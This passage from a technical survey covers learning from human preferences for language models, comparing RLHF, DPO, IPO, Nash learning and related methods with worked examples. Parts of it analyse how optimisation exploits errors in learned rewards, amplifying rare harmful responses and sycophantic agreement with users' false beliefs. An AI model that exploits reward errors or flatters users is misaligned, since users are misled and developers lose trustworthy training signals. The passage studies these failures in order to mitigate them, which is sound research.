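| Arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can reverse the reward | Yes, if people are almost indifferent |
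| A model can be close in every state and still give a very wrong reward because of narrow spikes | No, because each pair has only two answers |
| The squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the model's error | Yes with unlimited data, for rewards linear in known features and with enough curvature |
| A full list of the errors that preserve the policy order | Unproved for choices that no reward reproduces exactly |

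## When does a biased reward change the trained policy?

The effect of an error in the learned reward depends on how developers use the reward. Best-of-$N$ sampling depends only on how the reward ranks responses, while KL-penalised training and choices between a safe response and a gamble also depend on how far apart the scores are.

### Stretching one gap

Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0, and a biased fit raises A's score to 2.5. The ranking is still correct, but A's lead over B is three times its true size. The table assumes a reference policy that produces each response equally often and a penalty strength $\beta$ of 1.

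| Learned scores of A, B, C | Shares with best-of-4 | Shares with KL-penalised training | Average true reward after training | KL divergence after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1, 0 | 80%, 19%, 1% | 55%, 33%, 12% | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| 2.5, 1, 0 | 80%, 19%, 1% | 77%, 17%, 6% | 1.32 | 0.42 |

The stretched gap has no effect on best-of-4 sampling, but it moves the trained policy too far from the reference. The average true reward rises, but after subtracting the penalty it is 0.90 instead of 1.01. Most of this error is equivalent to a penalty that is too weak. Raising $\beta$ to 1.87 brings the divergence back to 0.15 and gives an average true reward of 1.14, almost as high as with the true scores.

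The error does more damage when the outcome is uncertain. If a chatbot guesses what an ambiguous question means, and the guess leads to A or C with equal chance, guessing appears to be worth 1.25. Training then favours guessing over B, a general answer, although B is actually better on average.

Developers can also change the spacing between scores on purpose. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) argues that Bradley–Terry rewards don't account for diminishing returns, because they can keep rising as an already good response improves. It proposes replacing the score $r$ with $\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference score for the same prompt. Raising the score from 0 to 1 above the reference then adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 above adds only 0.01.

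Training can also use only the reward's ranking of responses. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than $y$. If ties are rare, best-of-$N$ sampling returns $y$ with probability $N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,U(y)^{N-1}$. This distribution is also the optimal KL-penalised policy for the reward $\log U(y)$ with $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. *BOND* (2024) uses this equivalence to train a policy that imitates best-of-$N$ sampling, and *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) proposes a related objective. Stretching the gap between two rewards without changing the ranking does not change $U$, so it does not change either objective.

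### What a correct ranking guarantees

Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward and $g$ any numerical property of a response, such as its length. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show that KL-penalised training changes the average of $g$ for a prompt by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\,e^{\hat r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat r/\beta}\big]}.$$

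The average of $g$ therefore rises when responses with high $g$ tend to have high $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. If $g$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ ranks all responses correctly, $g$ and $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ increase together, so their covariance cannot be negative. Training then never lowers the average true reward below the reference policy's, even if $\hat r$ gets the sizes of the reward differences between responses wrong.

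This guarantee holds only if the ranking is correct for every response the policy could give, including very rare ones, and the policy can adjust the probability of each response separately. Large language models are unlikely to meet either condition exactly.

### Errors on rare responses

Suppose 1 percent of a language model's responses are harmful, and the reward model scores these above all others but otherwise ranks responses correctly. The reward model still orders 98 percent of random pairs correctly. But harmful responses become more common as optimisation gets stronger, rising from 4 percent of outputs with best-of-4 sampling to 63 percent with best-of-100.

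Lukas Fluri and colleagues call this problem error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below $\epsilon$ on it leads to a policy with low regret. Regret here is how far a policy's expected reward falls short of the best policy's, as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst policies' expected rewards.

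If the data cover every action in every state, they are safe when the average error $\epsilon$ is small enough. But the required $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest state-action pair. If that probability is one in a million, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error of at most about 0.00000007 of the reward range, even in the most favourable case. Fluri and colleagues prove that this limit is correct to within a factor of $\sqrt2$.

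For a fixed $\epsilon$, the data are unsafe if some bad policy uses only states and actions whose total probability in the data is below $\epsilon$. A reward model can then greatly overrate this policy without exceeding the allowed error. If there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies with no states and actions in common, no data distribution is safe. For example, a chatbot might give harmful answers in many unusual styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, and training data cannot cover all of them well.

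A biased reward can change the trained policy even with a KL penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful response once in a million, all other responses score 0, and the reward model wrongly gives the harmful one 1.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives the harmful response 77 percent of the time. Only about two in a million pairs of responses from the reference policy contain it, so a test on held-out comparisons would almost certainly miss the error. Fluri and colleagues prove a general version of this result for RLHF with Bradley–Terry choices.

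These worst-case results do not show how likely training is to produce such a reward model. Fluri and colleagues expect neural networks to do better than the worst case, and they consider their results only weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study the average case instead. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can improve the average reward by more than

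$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the data contain no information about the rest. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.001$, the limit stops rising once $K$ reaches 6.4. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this threshold by only about 0.7. Beyond this threshold, moving further from the reference policy cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting errors in the learned reward.

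Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. They trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its choices, then measured how much best-of-$N$ sampling and KL-penalised selection raised the score assigned by the large model. A curve of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. The simulated choices were either noiseless or followed the Bradley–Terry model, so the experiment does not measure the added effect of a wrong choice model.

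### When the policy cannot represent the reward

DPO can fail even if people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, trace this to the limited set of policies that a network can represent. If no policy in the set has an implicit reward equal to the true one, up to a constant for each prompt, DPO settles on the closest available:

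$$\min_\theta \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\Big\|\,p_\theta(y\succ y'\mid x)\Big).$$

Here $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons of each pair, $p^*$ is the true choice probability, and $p_\theta$ is the probability implied by the policy. DPO is therefore misspecified even though the choice model is correct, and its result depends on which pairs people compare.

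In their example, responses $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Raising $\theta$ makes $a_1$ more likely and $a_2$ less likely.

If most comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_3$, DPO raises $\theta$ to reflect people's preference for $a_1$ over $a_3$. Raising $\theta$ also makes $a_2$, the best response, less likely. The table shows the results for two sets of comparisons.

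| Method | Comparisons of $a_1$–$a_2$, $a_2$–$a_3$, $a_1$–$a_3$ | Shares of $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.90 |
| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO | Either set | 19%, 51%, 30% | 1.20 |

With the unbalanced comparisons, DPO reverses the order of the two best responses, and the trained policy earns less reward than the starting policy. The starting policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time, so poor coverage is not the cause. Two-stage RLHF with the correct reward could not do worse than the starting policy. The KL penalty is zero at the starting policy, so any policy that scores at least as well on the RLHF objective must earn at least as much reward.

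The remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset $\delta(x,y)$ to the implicit reward of each response during training. The offsets absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot represent. To prevent them from absorbing anything the policy could use, Gopalan and colleagues require that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

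Near the reference policy, adding such offsets to a reward does not change the policy RLHF reaches. In the example, the condition requires equal offsets for $a_1$ and $a_2$. With $\beta=1$, the true rewards $(1,2,0)$ are the sum of the implicit rewards $(-0.5,0.5,0)$ and the offsets $(1.5,1.5,0)$. The sum matches people's choices on every pair, so the number of comparisons of each pair no longer matters.

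The argument is accurate only if a strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference. With $\beta=1$, which reproduces the DPO results in the table, the best penalised policy of this form has an average reward of about 1.42. AuxDPO gets only about half of the way there.

Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Training on UltraFeedback raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, from 25 percent to 39 percent with AuxDPO and to 27 percent with DPO. AuxDPO beat DPO in all their main comparisons, though a third method, IPO, beat AuxDPO in one. AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when they trained only a small part of the network, as the theory predicts. But it adds two variables per comparison, and these might help for reasons unrelated to the theory.

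### RLHF or DPO?

Two-stage RLHF can fail differently, because its reward model may be unable to represent the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou et al., 2025) compares the two methods by true reward minus the KL penalty, assuming that people follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the data are unlimited.

| | The network can represent the best policy | It cannot |
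|---|---|---|
| The reward model can represent the true reward | Both methods find the best policy | RLHF is at least as good |
| It cannot | DPO is at least as good | Either can be better |

When neither the reward model nor the policy is flexible enough, RLHF and DPO still perform equally well if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same rewards. In that case, online DPO, which compares responses from the current policy, can outperform both methods. When only the policy is limited, online DPO doesn't always match RLHF.

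Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is harder to represent than a reward. A reward model scores finished responses, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its probabilities for the next token must reflect how good the likely continuations are, so a network of the same size is less likely to be able to represent the policy than the reward.

They also find that DPO can be less accurate than a reward model when data is limited, even if both models are flexible enough. In a task they construct, only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error of a reward model can fall to about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$. Ignoring constants, these bounds imply a larger error for DPO only when $n$ is below about $d^2/(k\log d)$, or roughly a million comparisons if 10 of 10,000 features matter. To reach its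 lower error, the reward model also needs a fitting method designed for sparse rewards.

In small experiments with a version of GPT-2, RLHF did better when the researchers froze half of the policy network, and online DPO did better when they restricted the reward model. RLHF used the true reward in the test with the frozen network, so it had no errors from reward learning.

### How agreement spreads

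Sycophancy, which Shapira and colleagues define as agreement with a user's false belief, is one example of a biased reward changing behaviour. Let $g$ be 1 for a response that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user. By the covariance formula, training increases agreement exactly when the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ is higher among agreeing responses than among correcting ones. The effect is small if the reference policy almost always agrees or almost always corrects.

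With a strong KL penalty, training shifts probability toward the group of responses with the higher average reward. With a weaker penalty, a few very high scores in the other group can reverse the shift. Suppose the reference policy produces agreeing and correcting responses equally often, and agreeing responses all score 1. A tenth of correcting responses score 5 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.5. Training raises the share of agreeing responses to 51 percent with $\beta=10$ but lowers it to 15 percent with $\beta=1$.

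To trace the bias back to annotators, Shapira and colleagues pair agreeing responses with correcting ones and average the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing response. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting responses. It can be negative even when people prefer the agreeing response in most comparisons. For example, if nine tenths of agreeing responses score 1, the rest score −10, and correcting responses score 0, people prefer the agreeing response 66 percent of the time, but the mean reward of agreeing responses is −0.1.

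If the model is misspecified, the average log-odds and the learned gap can have opposite signs. In the earlier four-response case, a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct them. The reference policy produces a, b, c and d 10, 50, 30 and 10 percent of the time, respectively.

| Pair | Share of agree–correct pairs | People pick the first | Log-odds | The fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
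| a against c | 12.5% | 41.4% | −0.35 | 40% |
| a against d | 4.2% | 12.6% | −1.94 | 50% |
| b against c | 62.5% | 35.6% | −0.59 | 47% |
| b against d | 20.8% | 98.0% | 3.89 | 58% |

Annotators' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316. But annotators also prefer d to c 94 percent of the time and c to b 64 percent of the time. Together with the preference for b over d, this forms a cycle, so the fit greatly reduces b's lead over d. Agreeing responses therefore get the lower mean reward, and weak optimisation reduces agreement. Swapping the two groups gives the harmful version, in which annotators' average log-odds favour correction but training increases agreement.

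Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal requires a large enough prediction error. If the true and predicted probabilities for these pairs all lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the average prediction error is $\varepsilon$, the learned gap is at least the average log-odds minus $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. With probabilities between 20 and 80 percent and an average error of 2 percentage points, the learned gap is positive whenever the average log-odds exceed 0.125. The bound is useless in the four-response case because one probability is 98 percent and the errors are large.

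The experiments used prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, and public reward models scored them. Agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The instructions that produced the two kinds of response may also have changed their style, which could explain part of the difference in reward.

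The researchers then applied best-of-$N$ sampling. As $N$ grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. They had measured the gaps on responses from a different language model, so the pattern was not specific to one model's outputs. The experiment shows that reward gaps predict behaviour, but it does not show whether the gaps came from annotators' preferences or from a misspecified fit.

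To prevent the increase, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses when the user is wrong. The smallest sufficient penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the average $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ among agreeing responses to the average among the other responses, or zero if training would not increase agreement. The penalty is 0.37 in the example with $\beta=10$. It returns agreement to the reference policy's rate while changing the trained policy as little as possible in KL divergence. This works whether the bias came from annotators or from fitting the reward model, but requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs.

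## Can training do without a reward score?

No reward score can reproduce cyclic preferences, so some methods train the policy directly on choice probabilities. They train it to give responses that people would usually choose over the alternatives. This needs no link function, but researchers must decide what the alternatives are.

### Identity preference optimization

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from a general objective. Let $p(y\succ y')$ be the true probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, let $\mu$ be the distribution of competing responses, and let $\Psi$ be any function that never decreases. The policy should maximise

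$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(p(y\succ y'))\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the first term is the expected reward plus a constant, so the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets $\Psi(p)=p$, so the policy maximises its chance of winning a comparison.

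The log-odds grow without limit as a preference approaches certainty. If one response always beats another, DPO therefore trains the model never to give the losing response, however strong the KL penalty. Small samples often make a preference look certain by chance. A response that people prefer 80 percent of the time has a 51 percent chance of winning all of three comparisons, and with one label per pair, every observed win rate is 0 or 100 percent. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF with a separate reward model is less affected because regularisation keeps the fitted rewards finite.

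IPO's best policy is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,p(y\succ\mu)/\beta},$$

where $p(y\succ\mu)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a random draw from $\mu$. This chance cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. Suppose there are two equally common responses and one always wins. Its chance of beating a random draw is 75 percent, counting a draw of itself as half a win, and the other's is 25 percent. With a uniform reference policy, IPO gives the winner 62 percent of the time at $\beta=1$ and 99 percent at $\beta=0.1$.

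Training on recorded choices uses a squared loss:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}{\pi(y^-)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

DPO lowers its loss by raising this log-ratio without limit, whereas IPO fits it to a fixed target. If people sometimes choose $y$ and sometimes $y'$, the targets for the two choices have opposite signs and average to $(p(y\succ y')-\tfrac12)/\beta$. When $y$ and $y'$ are drawn independently from $\mu$, the least-squares solution is the policy given above. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both methods on three options with one comparison per pair. The first option beat both others, and the second beat the third. DPO ended up always choosing the first option at every penalty strength they tried. The exact IPO solution at $\beta=1$ chooses the three options 45, 32 and 23 percent of the time.

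IPO does not fit a reward, but it still ranks responses by a single number. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as RLHF in which the reward is the win rate against the reference policy. If the compared responses are drawn independently, a Bradley–Terry fit produces the same ranking, so the two methods differ mainly in how far they move the policy from the reference.

One of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' experiments seems to contradict this. Of four options, the last beat each of the others 75 percent of the time. The first beat the second 99 percent of the time but usually lost to the other two. With $\beta=0.1$, IPO favoured the last option and DPO favoured the first. But the last option had the highest average win rate, so DPO would also have favoured it if all pairs had been equally common and training had converged. The difference probably came from sampling or optimisation.

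The squared loss has two weaknesses. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that zero loss does not guarantee a correct ranking, because IPO adds a fixed margin to the reference policy's log-odds of the better response over the worse one. If the reference policy gives the worse response 100 times as often as the better one, a perfect IPO fit at $\beta=0.5$ still gives it about 37 times as often. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that the loss controls only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. Both probabilities can fall together, which shifts probability to responses that nobody has compared.

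### A game between two policies

IPO assumes a fixed opponent $\mu$, and its result depends on which $\mu$ is chosen. Munos and colleagues instead propose Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that does well against every opponent.

The method begins with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. Developers can start with a language model prompted to pick the better answer, then train it on human choices. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it learns the true probability for every pair in the data, regardless of how often each pair appears. Developers can therefore keep the model between rounds of training and update it with new comparisons.

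The preference model defines a game in which two players each choose a policy, and a player's payoff is the probability that its response wins. The goal is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\,p(\pi\succ\pi').$$

One player's gain is the other's loss, and each policy can randomise over responses, so John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that the game has an equilibrium. Because both players have the same options, neither has an advantage, and the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other. This holds even if preferences form a cycle.

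In rock-paper-scissors, every fixed choice loses to something, but playing each option a third of the time wins half the time on average against any opponent (again counting ties as half a win). More generally, suppose A beats B with probability $\tfrac12+a$, B beats C with probability $\tfrac12+b$, and C beats A with probability $\tfrac12+c$, with $a$, $b$ and $c$ all positive. The equilibrium mixes A, B and C in the proportions $b:c:a$. A's advantage against this mixture is proportional to $a\cdot c-c\cdot a=0$. The same holds for B and C, so no response beats the mixture.

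Munos and colleagues describe a population of three types of people, each with a strong opinion about one pair of responses and no preference about the others. If the types make up 30, 35 and 35 percent of the population, people prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ 65 percent of the time, $y_1$ to $y_3$ 67.5 percent and $y_3$ to $y_2$ 67.5 percent. The equilibrium policy gives $y_1$ 35 percent of the time, $y_2$ 35 percent and $y_3$ 30 percent. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to data in which each pair is equally common scores $y_1$ highest, so a policy that maximises its reward without a penalty always gives $y_1$. If the first type instead made up slightly more than a third of the population, that policy would switch entirely to $y_2$, while the equilibrium would change only slightly.

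Adding an exact copy of a response also leaves the equilibrium essentially unchanged. In Procaccia and colleagues' example, where adding a copy of c moves the top score from a to b, the equilibrium gives a 42 percent of the time, b 15 percent and c 42 percent. With the copy added, c and its copy share c's original 42 percent.

With a KL penalty for both players, the equilibrium is unique and satisfies

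$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,p(y\succ\pi)/\beta}.$$

This is IPO's solution with the policy as its own opponent. The table applies both solutions to the earlier example, in which people pick A over B 60 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent and A over C 70 percent. It assumes a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$.

| Opponent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: A, B and C equally common | 49% | 49% | 2% |
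| Fixed: 10% A, 10% B, 80% C | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Fixed: 45% A, 45% B, 10% C | 65% | 32% | 2% |
| The policy itself | 68% | 28% | 4% |

As the penalty weakens, the equilibrium approaches a policy that always gives A, which beats both other responses.

### Reaching the equilibrium

Training may never reach an equilibrium even when one exists. In the repeated rounds of IPO that Chen and colleagues analyse, each new policy is the best reply to the previous one, so the policies can cycle without settling. Smaller steps help, but with many standard algorithms only the average of all past policies converges. Using that average means keeping many versions of a large language model, which takes a lot of storage.

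Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by playing against a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

$$\bar\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta_t\beta},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\bar\pi_t(y)\,e^{\,\eta_t\,p(y\succ\bar\pi_t)}.$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size. With exact probabilities and a suitable step size, the latest policy itself converges, and its KL divergence from the equilibrium after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. For $\beta=0.1$, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps. The version for language models approximates these updates with reinforcement learning, so the guarantee does not cover it.

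IPO can reach the same equilibrium. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies online IPO, in which the current policy generates both responses and a preference model labels them. It proves that the expected update of online IPO is the same as when a policy plays the penalised game against itself.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) also trains a single policy against itself, using a method called SPO. A second copy is unnecessary because two copies that started out identical would receive the same updates. The agent produces several samples of behaviour, each sample earns a reward equal to its win rate against the others, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises this reward. The reward changes as the policy improves.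 The convergence guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all steps.

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a reward model that they kept updating on new comparisons. On three options with cyclic preferences, SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly, while the reward model led to a policy that nearly always chose one option. On simulated robot tasks with a true reward, SPO learned at least as fast as the reward model when the comparisons had no errors. When they reversed some of the answers at random, SPO did noticeably worse than the reward model on some tasks, probably because it had no model to average out the errors.

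Wu and colleagues adapted self-play to language models in 2024 with a method called SPPO. In each round, SPPO estimates how often each response beats the current policy. It then trains the next policy so that the change in each response's log probability is proportional to its win rate minus one half.

### Scores with more than one number

A preference model that reads two responses together has to process every pair separately. For eight responses to a prompt, this means 28 evaluations, while a reward model needs eight. Zhang and colleagues proposed a cheaper alternative in 2024, the general preference model, which gives each response a vector instead of a single number. In its simplest form, response $i$ has two coordinates $(u_i,v_i)$, and

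$$P(i\succ j)=\sigma(u_iv_j-v_iu_j).$$

If every $v$ is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model with $u$ as the score. Three vectors of equal length pointing 120 degrees apart produce a cycle. Two coordinates can match any choice probabilities among three responses, provided none is 0 or 1. For example, the vectors (0.85, 1), (2.20, 3.07) and (0, 1) reproduce the percentages of 60, 90 and 70 that no single score can match. Larger sets of responses can require more coordinates. With enough coordinates, the model can represent any log-odds, so the logistic function does not restrict it.

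### Combining two imperfect models

Learned preference models also make mistakes. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes DRPO, which can correct for them. It aims to maximise how often the policy beats the reference policy, as IPO does when the reference policy is the opponent.

There are two simple ways to estimate this win rate. One is to sample responses from the new policy and ask the preference model, which fails if the preference model is wrong. The other is to reweight the recorded human choices by how much more likely each response is under the new policy than under the old one. This fails if the developer is wrong about the old policy's probabilities, for example because a different language model wrote the responses. DRPO combines them. For a record with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $Z$ be 1 if $y_1$ won and 0 otherwise, let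 $\hat g$ be the preference model's prediction, and let $w(y)=\pi(y)/\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. The estimate is the average over all records of

$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_a)\big]+\frac12\big(w(y_1)-w(y_2)\big)\big(Z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big).$$

The first term is the preference model's estimate, and the second corrects it using the model's errors on real choices. Those errors average to zero with any weights if the preference model is right, and the correction removes the model's error exactly if the weights are right.

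Suppose the old policy gave A, B and C equally often, and we want to estimate the win rate of a policy that always gives A. The true win rate is 60 percent. A useless preference model that predicts 50 percent for every pair estimates it at 50 percent, and the correction adds the missing 10 points. If the developer wrongly thinks the old policy gave A half of the time, the correction adds only 6.7 points. The remaining error of 3.3 points is the preference model's error (10 points) times the relative error in the weight (one third).

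Xu and colleagues prove that the trained policy's shortfall also depends on the product of the two errors. In their bounds for standard methods, errors in the reward model affect RLHF directly, and errors in the assumed reference policy affect DPO directly. The practical version of their method limits extreme weights, so its correction is incomplete.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use a related idea to make Bradley–Terry training less noisy. Their method, VRPO, trains a more flexible preference model first. The loss for the main model then has three parts:

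- the usual loss on people's recorded choices
- minus the loss that the flexible model predicts for those same pairs
- plus the loss that it predicts for new pairs from the reference policy

If the developer knows the reference policy, the last two parts cancel on average, and subtracting the second removes much of the noise in the first. When the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified, VRPO still converges to the usual population fit, so it reduces the random error around that fit but not the bias. VRPO is also doubly robust, but Ye and colleagues prove this only for the case where the main model is correct.

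### Labels without comparisons

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the logistic choice model with a different assumption about how people value outcomes. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that KTO takes its measure of value from prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, KTO learns from labels that mark single responses as good or bad, so it does not need pairs, and it treats good and bad responses asymmetrically because people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains. KTO can therefore be misspecified too, if people's judgments do not follow its value function.

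### Better objectives or fresher data?

Many of these methods train on new responses from the current policy, while DPO and the original IPO use a fixed dataset, so comparing them directly mixes the effect of the objective with the effect of fresh data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a theorem by Song and colleagues on why fresh data can matter. To guarantee the best policy, methods with a fixed dataset need data covering the responses of every possible policy, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only the best policy's responses.

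The table shows how often a language model acting as judge preferred the first method's responses.

| Comparison | Task | First method wins | Which method trains on new responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO against online DPO (Calandriello and colleagues) | Summaries | 61% | Both |
| Online IPO against RLHF (Calandriello and colleagues) | Summaries | 79% | Both |
| IPO-MD against Nash-MD (Calandriello and colleagues) | Summaries | 61% | Both |
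| Best Nash-MD version against RLHF (Munos and colleagues) | Summaries | 60% | Both |
| DRPO against RLHF (Xu and colleagues) | Dialogue | 57% | Both |
| DRPO against IPO (Xu and colleagues) | Summaries | 98.5% | DRPO only |
| VRPO against DPO (Ye and colleagues) | Dialogue | 78–81% | VRPO only |
| VRPO against IPO (Ye and colleagues) | Dialogue | 75–81% | VRPO only |

The largest win rate was DRPO's against IPO, but the two aim for nearly the same policy, so estimation, new responses or tuning must explain most of the gap, and the result does not show that one objective is better. DRPO and RLHF are the most closely matched pair, since both used the same Bradley–Terry reward model and trained on new responses. DRPO's advantage over RLHF was much smaller.

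The comparison between online IPO and online DPO also comes close to isolating the effect of the objective, because the same preference model labelled the responses for both. But IPO-MD, a variant of IPO that samples from a mixture of the current and reference policies, beat Nash-MD by about the same amount, even though the two methods have the same solution when their settings match. Differences in optimisation alone can therefore produce a 61 percent win rate. Calandriello and colleagues fixed the RLHF policy in advance and then selected versions of the other methods by how well they beat it, which inflates the 79 percent. Their policy had only 770 million parameters, and they tested it on a single task.

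In Munos and colleagues' experiment, results depended heavily on the opponent used in training. Their best Nash-MD version beat RLHF 60 percent of the time, while a policy trained only to beat the original model did so 15 percent of the time. They caution that the experiment does not establish whether Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the two methods used different learned models.

VRPO's advantage comes from more than its loss function. Ye and colleagues built it on a variant of DPO that won only 40 to 46 percent of comparisons against ordinary DPO. When they used a poorly matched reference policy on a summarization task, VRPO still beat DPO, but by a smaller margin.

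### Errors in the preference model

Giving up the single score makes it harder to generalise from limited data. For 100 responses, a Bradley–Terry model has to learn 99 score differences, while an unrestricted preference model has to learn 4,950 probabilities, one for each pair. The unrestricted model has to use similarities between responses to predict preferences for pairs that nobody has compared, and it can be badly wrong about pairs unlike those in its training data.

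Training can exploit these errors just as it exploits errors in a reward. If the preference model wrongly predicts that some odd response beats every other response 51 percent of the time, the equilibrium policy without a penalty always gives that response. The KL penalty makes the policy less sensitive to such errors. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, a predicted win rate of 51 percent raises the favoured response's probability only from 50 to 52.5 percent.

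Self-play also takes more computation than training on a fixed dataset. Swamy and colleagues note that it needs at least two responses per prompt to calculate a reward, while a reward model can score a single response. IPO avoids this extra computation because it can train on the same fixed dataset as DPO.

### Is winning the right goal?

Munos and colleagues argue that an equilibrium can reflect the diversity of people's preferences better than the response with the highest reward. This is true of their cyclic example. But if one response beats every other by majority vote, the equilibrium without a penalty always gives that response, even if 49 percent of people prefer something else. A penalty restores some variety. With two responses, a 60 percent majority, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, the policy gives the majority's choice 73 percent of the time.

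Win rates also don't measure how much people care. Even with a perfect preference model, the equilibrium without a penalty would leave out the Pell Grant information. But no method that uses only comparisons can always avoid such losses, and Gölz and colleagues' bounds suggest that Nash learning's worst-case guarantee is close to the best possible.

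## Can the mismatch be detected or reduced at the source?

Developers who keep the Bradley–Terry model can test whether it fits people's answers before training, but this requires several labels on the same pairs, which most preference datasets lack. They can also change how they collect answers so that the model fits better.

### Testing whether one scale fits

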